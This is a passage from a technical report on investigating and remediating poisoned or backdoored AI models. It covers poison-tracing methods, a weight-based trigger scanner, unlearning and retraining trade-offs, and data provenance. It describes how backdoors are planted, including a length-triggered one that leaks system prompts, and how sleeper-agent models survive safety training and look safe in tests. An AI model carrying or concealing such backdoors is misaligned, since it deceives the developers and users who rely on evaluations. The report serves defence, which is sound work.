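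In one test on an image classifier, the loss on the attack input started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the program removed a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 when it removed a poisoned one, so the two cases were easy to tell apart.

Shan and colleagues ran nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 attack inputs for each. They report precision, the share of flagged examples that really were poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged. Six of the nine combinations cover all the attacks and datasets:

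| Attack | Training set | Examples | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR10 (small images) | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Trojan | VGGFace (faces) | 2,622,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Eyeglasses as trigger | Wenger Face | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope (clean-label) | CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Witches' Brew (clean-label) | ImageNet (photographs) | 1,281,167 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
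| Malware backdoor (clean-label) | EMBER (program files) | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The poisoned examples that the method missed seem to have mattered little. In the eyeglasses test, the team deleted only the poisoned photos it had missed and repeated the attack. The attack's success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they deleted the same number of poisoned photos at random.

The method also helps determine whether an attacker caused the mistake at all. Ordinary errors depend on many details of the model, so removing either cluster should disturb them, and the program then finds nothing to discard in the first round. Shan and colleagues tested this on ordinary errors and on inputs altered to fool a clean model, and the program never attributed either to poisoning. They warn about a "false flag", in which an attacker designs an input that the program wrongly traces to an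 innocent data supplier, and they want a person to confirm any accusation.

These results are strong, but the conditions favoured the investigator. The three attacks that changed labels poisoned 10% of the training data, whereas the attack in the 250-document experiment needed to poison only about one document in a million.

### Influence estimation

Influence estimation scores each training example by how much it contributed to a particular output. Measuring this directly means retraining without the example and seeing what changes, so a million examples would require a million training runs. TracIn, devised by Pruthi and colleagues, instead estimates the scores from checkpoints of the original run.

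The idea follows from the training rule. A step on a training example *z* moves the weights by −η · ∇*L*(*z*). To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on the bad output *z*′ by η times the product of the two gradients. (The loss on *z*′ treats the bad output as the correct answer, so a lower loss means the model is more likely to produce it.) The product multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. It is large when both point the same way, meaning that learning the example also taught the bad output. The checkpoint version of TracIn adds up these products:

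score(*z*, *z*′) = Σₜ (ηₜ / *b*) · ⟨∇*L*(*z*; *w*ₜ), ∇*L*(*z*′; *w*ₜ)⟩

where *w*ₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint *t*, ηₜ for the learning rate at that point, and *b* for the number of examples in a batch.

An invented model with two weights and two checkpoints shows how this works and where it fails. The learning rate is 0.1 and the batch size is 1. Example A is ordinary but difficult, and example B is poisoned.

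| Gradient of | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad output | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Example A | (10, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Example B | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.03, 0.04) |

For A, the products are 10 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 30 and 0 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.4 = 2, so its score is 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2. For B, the products are 5 and 0.025, so its score is about 0.5. A, the innocent example, scores about six times as high as B, even though B's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the bad output's at both checkpoints.

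B scores lower because its gradients are small. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, explain why this happens so often with poisoned examples. These examples tend to share a simple cue, which a network learns early and confidently. Their loss is then tiny, and a tiny loss generally means a tiny gradient. The score therefore favours examples that the model still fits poorly, regardless of what it learned from them.

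Their correction is to divide each gradient by its own length before multiplying, so that only direction counts:

GAS(*z*, *z*′) = Σₜ (ηₜ / *b*) · ⟨∇*L*(*z*; *w*ₜ), ∇*L*(*z*′; *w*ₜ)⟩ / (‖∇*L*(*z*; *w*ₜ)‖ · ‖∇*L*(*z*′; *w*ₜ)‖)

GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. In the example, A's similarities are 30 / (10 × 5) = 0.6 and 2 / (5 × 0.5) = 0.8, so its score is 0.14. B's similarities are both 1, so B scores 0.20 and now ranks first.

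Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem with a deliberately easy test. They took 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes, added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane", and trained 30 networks. Every network then classified new zeros as airplanes. Without the 150 extra images, the answers were close to random, so those images were clearly responsible. None of the standard estimators consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples, and one ranked frogs highest. After the correction, the top five were consistently zeros. Hammoudeh and Lowd also report that GAS often found every malicious example in attacks on image, speech and text models, without flagging any clean data.

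Estimators that use only the final weights did much worse in the frog test than those that use several checkpoints, because the model's loss on the poisoned examples has usually collapsed by the end of training. This is a practical reason to preserve intermediate checkpoints when securing the evidence. Shan and colleagues had similar trouble with influence functions, an older method that also uses only the final weights. Precision and recall stayed below 69% on CIFAR10, and the team gave up on ImageNet after 15 days of computing on four GPUs.

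Influence functions may still be useful in a modified form. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method based on them that can work from a single affected test example. Retraining without the training examples it identified removed several kinds of poisoning, and the method did better than five other detection methods in the same experiments.

### Data from several contributors

A developer who buys data from ten suppliers may care more about which supplier to drop than about which files were bad. Identifying that supplier is harder when the suppliers keep their data private. Hospitals, for instance, can train a joint model using cryptographic methods that keep their records hidden from the servers that process them. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes a tracing tool for this setting.

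UTrace gives every training example a GAS score, then scores each data owner by the average of that owner's *k* highest-scoring examples. Averaging all of an owner's examples would hide an attacker who poisoned only 0.1% of a dataset. In the image experiments, *k* = 32 worked well for several attacks.

In tests with ten data owners, one to four of them malicious, UTrace identified over 95% of the malicious owners in the BadNet attack and wrongly flagged at most 0.02% of the innocent ones. It did far worse against clean-label attacks. For Witches' Brew, it flagged half of the malicious owners when there was one per model and none when there were four. Even then, the top-ranked owner was always malicious. An investigator could use the ranking to decide whose data to examine first, even where the score was too weak to justify an accusation.

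Rose and colleagues also found a weakness in tracing by simulated removal. If two owners hold copies of the same poison, removing either owner's data alone leaves the attack working, so both look innocent. Against an attack designed to exploit such weaknesses, an earlier tool of this kind identified fewer than 2% of the malicious owners, while UTrace identified about 90% or more. Rose and colleagues add that the fine-tuning shortcut in Poison Forensics differs from true removal in ways an attacker could use. An investigator should therefore not rely on Shan and colleagues' own tests of countermeasures, in which precision and recall fell only slightly.

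In the UTrace experiments, each owner held a similar mix of data, so the results don't show how well the scores work when one supplier provides most of the dataset or all the examples of one category, as is common in practice.

In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains the model on its own machine and sends only model updates. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) propose FLForensics in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* and present it as the first poison-tracing method for this setting. They argue for tracing partly on the grounds that prevention often fails. In their experiments, existing defences during training had limited effect when the clients' data differed greatly or when many clients were malicious.

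### The cost for a language model

None of these tracing experiments used a large generative language model. The text tests in UTrace, for example, used models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The method could in principle work the same way on a generative model, with the loss summed over the tokens of the bad output, but calculations suggest this would be difficult in practice.

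If a model trained on each document once, computing a gradient for every document at a single checkpoint takes about as much computation as the whole training run. Ten checkpoints would take about as much as ten training runs, so a full trace would need far more computation than the retraining it is meant to inform. The gradients would also be hard to store. In the 13-billion-parameter model from the 250-document experiment, one document's gradient fills 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the gradients for 260 million documents would fill nearly seven million terabytes for each checkpoint.

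Shortcuts reduce both the computation and the storage needed. Rose and colleagues use gradients from only the last layer or two, which takes little more computation than running the model on the data. They also multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it to a short list of numbers but roughly preserves the products. At 1,000 numbers per document, the same corpus would need about 520 gigabytes per checkpoint. But shortcuts can miss poisoned examples. UTrace's faster mode, which picks out likely examples with the uncorrected score, failed to pick the relevant poisoned ones in the film reviews.

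False alarms are a worse problem. Poison Forensics had 99.5% precision in the BadNet test on CIFAR10, which means it wrongly flagged about 25 of 45,000 clean images, or 0.055%. At the same rate, a corpus of 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, would produce about 143,000 false alarms. Nobody knows whether the rate would stay the same, but even if it were a hundred times lower, most of the flagged documents would be clean.

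Narrowing the search first makes tracing more practical. If the access logs and timeline point to one data source that makes up 1% of the corpus, scoring that source at ten checkpoints takes about a tenth of the compute of a training run. A fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples is small enough to score in full and falls within the range of sizes that Shan and colleagues tested.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

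*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that works from the weights, so it needs only the model's files and not the training corpus. It assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

The scanner relies on memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, and the backdoored models in these experiments reproduced their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. The scanner works in four stages.

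1. **Leakage.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied text.
2. **Recurring fragments.** It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The largest group supplies the candidates.
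3. **Scoring.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a set of ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Ranking.** It returns a list of likely triggers, ordered by score.

The scoring stage combines three signals. One comes from attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend to each other, but the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The scanner measures this as

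*L*(attention) = β · (1 / ((*N* − *X*) · *X*)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ

where the candidate fills the first *X* of *N* positions, *A*ᵢⱼ is the average attention from prompt position *i* to candidate position *j*, and β is a weight. A low value is suspicious. Harmless text that the model ignores could also give a low value, so attention is not enough by itself.

The scanner also measures entropy, the uncertainty in the model's output. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes the entropy towards 0. Finally, the scanner measures how much the output changes when the candidate trigger is added.

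The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, though another model was less easily triggered. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses. This makes a backdoor easier to find but its source harder to trace, because a string that activates the backdoor may never have appeared in the poisoned data. The team should therefore search the dataset for fragments and variants of a candidate trigger as well as the full string.

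Microsoft reports testing the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It says the scanner is effective and has a low false-positive rate, but gives no figure for either. A false alarm matters less here than in a list of suspected documents, because the team can add the candidate trigger to the start of some prompts and see whether the behaviour appears. They should also run the same prompts through an unrelated model, since some strings disrupt many models even though nobody planted them.

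The scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed reply. Microsoft says that triggers with varied results, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and that the scanner may miss other kinds. The experiments also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor in fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the scanner would find one learned from a few hundred documents in pretraining.

### Triggers that are not strings

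A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, with no fixed wording to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether such a trigger shows up in text the model generates freely, using a backdoor that responded to prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The test used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's full scanner, so the result is evidence against relying on leakage alone.

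Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind, such as "the year is 2028", from a known bad behaviour. A developer who has a few bad outputs and no explanation is in the same position. The researchers looked for changes to the model's internal state that produced the behaviour, then tried to work out what those changes represented. This recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

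*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. Investigators would have to do this on a copy, because the training changes the weights. They would also have to test any trigger the model outputs before relying on it.

Even when investigators know the trigger, finding where the model responds to it may not reveal how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch.

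### Why finding some poison is not finding all of it

Suppose the team recovers a working trigger, searches the dataset and finds 180 documents that contain it, all from one website. This is good evidence about how the poison got in, but it doesn't show that the search found every poisoned document. Laboratory researchers can compute recall because they planted the poison themselves, but an investigator doesn't know how many poisoned documents there are.

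The number of poisoned documents the team misses matters because the threshold in the 250-document experiment lay somewhere between 100 and 250. If an attacker planted 600 and the team removed 98% of them, the remaining 12 would probably do nothing. If the team removed only half, the remaining 300 could be enough to rebuild the backdoor in the new model.

The attacker may also have planted more than one backdoor. Shan and colleagues designed their method to explain one observed attack, and it deliberately leaves poison from unrelated attacks alone. Influence scores have the same limit because they estimate each example's effect on a particular bad output. If an attacker planted 250 documents for each of two triggers, investigators could remove every document for one and leave the other backdoor working and undetected.

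Retraining a small model without the flagged examples is a useful check. If the known trigger still works, the team has missed something. Even if it stops working, the team has learned only about that trigger.

A search can also find nothing. If a trigger works reliably but no document contains anything like it, the attacker may have inserted the examples through the data-loading script or replaced the weights directly, and the team should re-examine the code and the model registry. The dataset may also contain poisoned examples that show no sign of the behaviour they teach, so neither a text search nor a human reader would find them.

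Traced examples are more useful as evidence about a source than as a list of files to delete. If 180 poisoned documents came from one website, the other 40,000 documents from that site are suspect too, including those that no tool flagged.

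## Choosing between rollback, repair and full retraining

By this stage the team has a suspect model, an incomplete timeline and perhaps a list of suspect documents. It has to decide how much of the old work to keep. Keeping more saves money but means relying on more of what the attacker may have tampered with.

| Remedy | Main cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier release | A few hours, plus the loss of newer abilities | The team finished that release before the tampering |
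| Repair the suspect model | Usually a small fraction of the original computation | The repair removes every backdoor, including any that nobody has found |
| Retrain one part | One training stage, or one share of the data | The tampering reached only that part |
| Resume from a checkpoint | The rest of the training run | The tampering began after the checkpoint, and the remaining data and code are clean |
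| Retrain everything | A full training run | The data, code and machines are clean |

Repair can mean fine-tuning the model on good examples, or pruning, which disables selected weights or groups of weights. It can also mean unlearning, which is meant to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples.

### Going back to a checkpoint

*Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the simplest form of checkpoint rollback, which restores the checkpoint saved just before the first poisoned epoch (one pass through the training data) and repeats training from there with clean data. The computation required is proportional to (*e* − *s*) × *B*, where the poisoning ran from epoch *s* to epoch *e* and each epoch has *B* batches. The new weights are equivalent to those from an unattacked run. The experimenters knew *s* because they had planted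 the poison, whereas a developer has only the audit's estimate of it.

A team has to repeat any clean training that came after the attack. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that every update to the weights reflects all the updates before it, so the team can't remove the bad updates and keep the later ones.

Often no checkpoint qualifies for rollback. In the hypothetical audit described earlier, the last trusted point was 20 January and training began on 20 March, so every checkpoint from that run is suspect.

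If the attacker poisoned the dataset, the number of poisoned documents the model had trained on by a given checkpoint matters more than the checkpoint's date. Suppose 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through the run. By the 30% checkpoint, the model had trained on about 75 of them. In the 250-document experiment, 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor, so resuming from that checkpoint without the other 175 would probably be safe. But if the attacker planted 1,000, the model had already trained on about 300 by that checkpoint.

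### Further training as a repair

Ordinary fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor, even though it overwrites some of what a model has learned. Many researchers first came to doubt that it would after *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden behaviours and then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning (training on model answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding the answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (training against inputs that provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* showed that backdoors can last, but a developer cannot use it to predict how long a particular one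 will.

Souly and colleagues taught Pythia to switch to German in response to a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps to measure how the backdoor faded. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. In one model it fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule, but this result is a reason not to extrapolate from an early drop.

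*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor with no trigger text. Language models encode the position of every token, so a model can learn to react to the length of its input. The researchers poisoned a set of coding examples so that the model would reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, once the input reached about 64 tokens. The model leaked the prompt in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and in every trial at 67.

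They then fine-tuned the same model to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor still worked on about 40% of triggered inputs. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

Even though the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 40%, an attacker who tried ten times would still succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, if the attempts were independent. The news training was not designed as a repair, however, and taught the model nothing about long inputs or system prompts. The result shows that a developer cannot count on later training for another purpose to clean a model, but it doesn't show whether training aimed at the backdoor would have worked.

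### Unlearning when the poison is known

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning against poisoned data, under conditions more favourable than a real investigation would offer. They gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and the 355-million-parameter language model GPT-2, fine-tuned to classify film reviews.

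The simplest repair method is to continue training on the clean examples. Gradient ascent trains on the poisoned examples but adds the gradient step instead of subtracting it, so the model gets worse at what they taught it. Other methods retrain only the last few layers, or weaken the weights that matter most to the poisoned examples.

None of the eight repair methods consistently matched retraining without the poison. The best results came against indiscriminate poisoning, which simply makes a model less accurate. With 1,250 poisoned images in its training data, the classifier was 69.62% accurate. Continued training on clean images raised its accuracy to 86.69%, close to the 89.24% from full retraining. Gradient ascent lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 10%, equivalent to random guessing among ten categories.

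The results differed for targeted attacks, which cause errors only on chosen inputs and so are closer to a backdoor. Continued clean training typically failed against them, and gradient ascent helped on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. A method's success against one attack or on one kind of model therefore gives developers little assurance that it will work in their own case.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also built a sensitive test of whether a model has forgotten an example. They added faint random noise ξ to some training inputs and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed

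*I* = ⟨*g*, ξ⟩ / (ε · ‖*g*‖)

where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original, noise-free input and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model no longer depends on the noise, *I* averages zero over many examples. None of the methods passed this test fully, although most did well on a standard test of whether a model remembers its training data. An auditor who ran only the standard test could have approved them.

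The researchers offer two explanations. Poisoned examples may move the weights further than clean examples do, so a small amount of clean training cannot move them back. The movement may also be nearly perpendicular to the directions in which clean data pushes the weights, so clean training would hardly affect it. The researchers support both explanations with simple linear models, so these are only plausible hypotheses about a language model. GPT-2 is also far smaller than current systems, and better methods may exist by now.

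### Repairs that worked

More recent results are better. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with eight kinds of backdoor, each triggered by three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the text after it unchanged. The model learned to ignore the trigger in 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the tokens used in pretraining.

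Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one for French. Training for the same time on text without any trigger changed nothing, so ordinary forgetting did not cause the suppression. But two backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", still worked nearly 100% of the time after the removal of other types of backdoor. A developer who removed the German backdoor and confirmed that it was gone could therefore still have released a model with a working backdoor.

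Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it, which might also remove an attacker's. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with a related procedure on agents, which are models that act through software tools. Planting a known trigger with a harmless response erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning the planted trigger removed almost all the rest. That is a good rate for a method that needs so few resources. The researchers could measure it because they knew the original triggers, but a developer with one suspect model and an unknown trigger cannot tell whether the backdoor remains.

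Pruning has had some success too. Bouger and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which disabling roughly 3% of a model's attention heads could suppress a backdoor. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods on a small image classifier, found that a technique that pushes many weights towards zero gave the best balance between accuracy and removal of mislabelled examples. But results varied with the attack, even though the experimenters knew which examples were poisoned. One method no longer preserved accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

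*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) makes the best argument for repair over retraining. If investigators miss some of the poisoned data, retraining on what remains can restore the backdoor, whereas a repair method can sometimes generalise from the poison they found to the poison they missed. The paper's repair method, designed for this situation, lowered image models' accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

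Deleting only the flagged files before retraining can activate dormant poison in the remaining data. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes such an attack. The attacker plants poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect, then gets the developer to remove the second group, for instance through a deletion request. Dropping a whole suspect source avoids this if both groups came from it.

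Repairs also have to work against more than one attacker. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) put seven backdoors into one CIFAR-10 classifier. With existing defences, the attacks still succeeded 64.48% of the time on average, and 84.28% of the time on a traffic-sign dataset with six backdoors. The paper's method records how the loss on each training image changes during a short first run, discards the 40% of images whose loss curves differ most from those of 250 images known to be clean, and retrains on the rest. This reduced the attack success rates to 7.98% and 10.29%. The method is a form of full retraining, and it requires some data that the developer already trusts.

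Repair is reasonable as a temporary measure, or for a model that can do little damage. In other cases, the developer would be relying on a repair without being able to tell from the model's behaviour whether it had worked.

### Retraining one part, and SISA

Partial retraining is easiest when the tampering reached only fine-tuning. If an independent record shows that the pretrained model has not changed since before the attack, the team can repeat the fine-tuning without repeating the more expensive pretraining. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for language models, methods that change the training process to make later unlearning easier apply mostly to fine-tuning.

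Bourtoule and colleagues designed a more general scheme called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. They intended it for privacy, so that when a person withdraws their data, the developer can remove its influence without retraining everything.

1. The developer splits the data into shards, with each example in only one.
2. A separate model learns from each shard.
3. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the program saves the weights before adding each new slice.
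4. When a user asks a question, the models vote on the answer.

To remove an example, the developer finds the shard that contains it, restores the weights saved before training reached its slice, and retrains only that shard's model from there. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this made eight deletions from a simple dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On ImageNet, a much harder task, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy (how often the true category was among the model's top five answers) fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the accuracy drop on complex tasks to about 2 points. After a compromise, this requires a pretrained model that is not also suspected of compromise.

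Splitting the training data into more shards makes repairs faster but models less accurate. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), increasing the number of shards from 5 to 200 cut the time to retrain one shard of Covertype, a dataset about forest types, from 3.379 seconds to 0.0256 seconds, and lowered accuracy from 71.99% to 70.60%.

Bourtoule and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoning from their analysis. Scattered poison would remove the scheme's main advantage. If 250 poisoned documents are distributed at random among 20 shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)²⁵⁰, or about 3 in a million, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Putting each source in a single shard would confine a bad website to one model, but each model would then learn from a narrower range of text.

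Sharding might weaken an attack before anyone notices it. Splitting those 250 documents across 20 shards would leave each model with only 12 or 13, far below the 100 that failed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Neither team tested this inference, and an attacker who knew about the shards could plant 20 times as many documents.

Large language models are a poor fit for SISA. Each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text, every question would have to go through all of them, and free-form answers cannot be combined by a simple vote. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) judges SISA impractical for large language models because saving, retraining and running them takes too much computation and memory. Saving the weights is probably the smaller problem, since 1,000 saved copies of a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 26 terabytes, excluding the optimiser's state. Timing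 is a harder obstacle, because methods that need a special training process cannot help once a developer has trained and released a model in the ordinary way (*Unlearning in LLMs*, 2026).

### A rule for choosing the restart point

For most suspected backdoors in a large model, then, the serious choice is how far back to restart. A simple expected-cost rule makes the trade-off explicit. For each checkpoint *k*, compute

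total(*k*) = *C*ₖ + *p*ₖ × *L*

where *C*ₖ is the cost of the remaining training, *p*ₖ is the chance that the tampering came before that checkpoint, and *L* is the loss if it did. The developer chooses the checkpoint with the lowest total.

All the numbers in the following illustration are invented. Full training costs $50 million and *L* is $400 million.

| Restart at | Remaining training | *p*ₖ | *p*ₖ × *L* | Total |
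|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (full restart) | $50 million | 0.02 | $8 million | $58 million |
| 30% | $35 million | 0.05 | $20 million | $55 million |
| 60% | $20 million | 0.20 | $80 million | $100 million |
| 90% | $5 million | 0.60 | $240 million | $245 million |

Even a full restart carries some risk, because somebody may have tampered with the data or code before training began. The probability that tampering came before the chosen starting point cannot fall from one row of the table to the next, since any tampering before the 30% checkpoint also came before the 60% one.

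Restarting from the 30% checkpoint is only slightly cheaper than a full restart. If the checkpoint's chance of keeping the backdoor is 6% instead of 5%, the expected cost of using it becomes 35 + 0.06 × 400 = $59 million, and the full restart is cheaper. The checkpoint saves $15 million of training, so it is worth using only if it adds less than 15/400, or 3.75 percentage points, to the chance of keeping the backdoor.

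The same arithmetic works for repair. Suppose a repair costs $5 million, a tenth of the training budget. Its expected total cost would be below $55 million only if its chance of leaving a backdoor behind were below (55 − 5)/400, or 12.5%. None of the experiments above shows that a repair on an unknown backdoor in a large model meets that threshold.

### How weak the numbers are

*p*ₖ has to be estimated from the audit and the judgement of the people who did it, because no public record shows how often attackers tamper with training runs or at what stage. A careful auditor might put the chance of tampering before the 30% checkpoint between 2% and 15%. The total for that row would then be between $43 million and $95 million, so either answer could be right.

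Asking auditors whether they can rule out an extra 3.75 points of risk is more useful than asking them for an exact probability. If they cannot rule it out from the surviving logs and independent hashes, the full restart is safer and costs at most $15 million more in training.

A team can also use the rule to estimate the value of better evidence. For example, an investigation might establish for certain whether the tampering came before the 30% checkpoint. With the original numbers, there is a 95% chance that it did not, and the team would then restart from that checkpoint for $35 million. Otherwise the team would restart from zero for $50 million, with a 40% chance (0.02/0.05) of still losing $400 million, for an expected cost of $210 million. The expected cost across both cases is $43.75 million, so the investigation would be worth up to $11.25 million.

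*L* is at least as uncertain as the probabilities. It should include harm to users and others as well as the developer's own losses, and it depends on what the model can do. If *L* is $4 billion, the full restart has an expected cost of $130 million and the 30% restart $235 million, so the choice is no longer close. A company that could not survive the loss should be more cautious than the expected costs suggest.

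Training costs are easier to estimate but still uncertain, because developers of the largest models rarely publish them. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. A common approximation of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token puts its training at roughly 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or 2 × 10²², operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, which would cost about $35,000 at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. A run with a thousand times as much computation would cost $35 million at the same rate, excluding staff, later training stages and the cost of delay.

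Judging by these figures, retraining may be more affordable than is sometimes claimed. A suspected compromise should be rare, and for a small model one more training run may cost less than the investigation. *Unlearning in LLMs* calls even partial retraining "prohibitively expensive" for models with billions of parameters, but that survey is largely about removing selected information, including for privacy, where requests may keep arriving.

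Checking the data now helps a full restart more than it helps any checkpoint, because the checkpoint has already learned from the unchecked version. If the checks cut the full restart's risk from 0.02 to 0.01, its total cost falls from $58 million to $54 million, making it the cheapest option in the table.

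## Establishing which data can be trusted

Wherever the team restarts training, it has to decide which data the new run may use. "Verified" can mean that nobody has changed a file since a certain date, that the team knows where the file came from, or that nothing in it will teach the model bad behaviour, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Checks that support it | What can still be wrong |
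|---|---|---|
| The bytes are unchanged | Comparing the hash with a value kept outside the storage, or restoring a write-once copy | Somebody poisoned the file before the team hashed it |
| The origin is known | The supplier's signature, download logs, fetching the file again | The source itself published poisoned material |
| The content is harmless | Filters, reading samples, independent labelling | The poison takes a form that these checks cannot recognise |

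A matching hash supports only the claim about the bytes, and an accurate download log supports only the claim about origin.

The main government guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends hashes, an append-only signed record of every change to the data, and a digital signature from each person who revises a dataset. These measures help show whether the data has been altered and where it came from. For the content itself, the guidance recommends that developers check "as much as possible" that a dataset is free of malicious material before they take it in, and sign it at that point. It also suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, although a supplier could honestly certify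 data containing poison that nobody has found.

The manifest should therefore record each claim about a file separately. For example, it might record that the file matches a hash deposited with an outside auditor on 10 January, that the publisher signed it, and that reviewers read 1,000 of its documents and found nothing. Later readers can then judge the evidence for themselves, which they couldn't do from a single tick in a "verified" column.

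### Sorting the sources

The team first asks who could have written to each source, and when. That means anyone who could publish at the origin before the download, or anyone with write access to the developer's storage afterward. A break-in in March cannot have altered an offline copy made in January, but a stranger could have poisoned the web pages in that copy years earlier.

For an invented developer, the sorting might look like this:

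| Source | Who could have changed it | First decision |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed books, delivered on disk and kept offline | The publisher and the few staff who handled the disk | Use after checking hashes and a sample |
| Web crawl on write-once storage since before the last trusted point | Anyone who could publish a page before the crawl | Use after content checks |
| Web crawl on ordinary storage | The same people, plus the intruder | Restore from an older copy or quarantine |
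| Labels from contractors | The contractors and the labelling tool's administrators | Relabel a sample from each account |
| Chat logs since the suspect model's release | Users, and the suspect model itself | Exclude |
| Dataset that nobody can trace | Unknown | Quarantine |

These decisions are inferences from the known routes of attack, and a developer with different risks might choose differently.

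If a clean copy exists, restoring it is usually the remedy that takes the least work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, which lets a program add files but not change them, along with copies in separate places and regular re-hashing. The team takes the newest copy that predates the last trusted point and checks it against an independent hash, because write-once storage also preserves files that were already poisoned when they were added.

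Quarantine means moving data to storage that training jobs cannot read. The team should not delete it, because someone may later find records that show where it came from.

### Addresses whose content changes

One way to check data from the web is to fetch each page again and compare it with the stored copy. The results can be hard to interpret because web content changes constantly.

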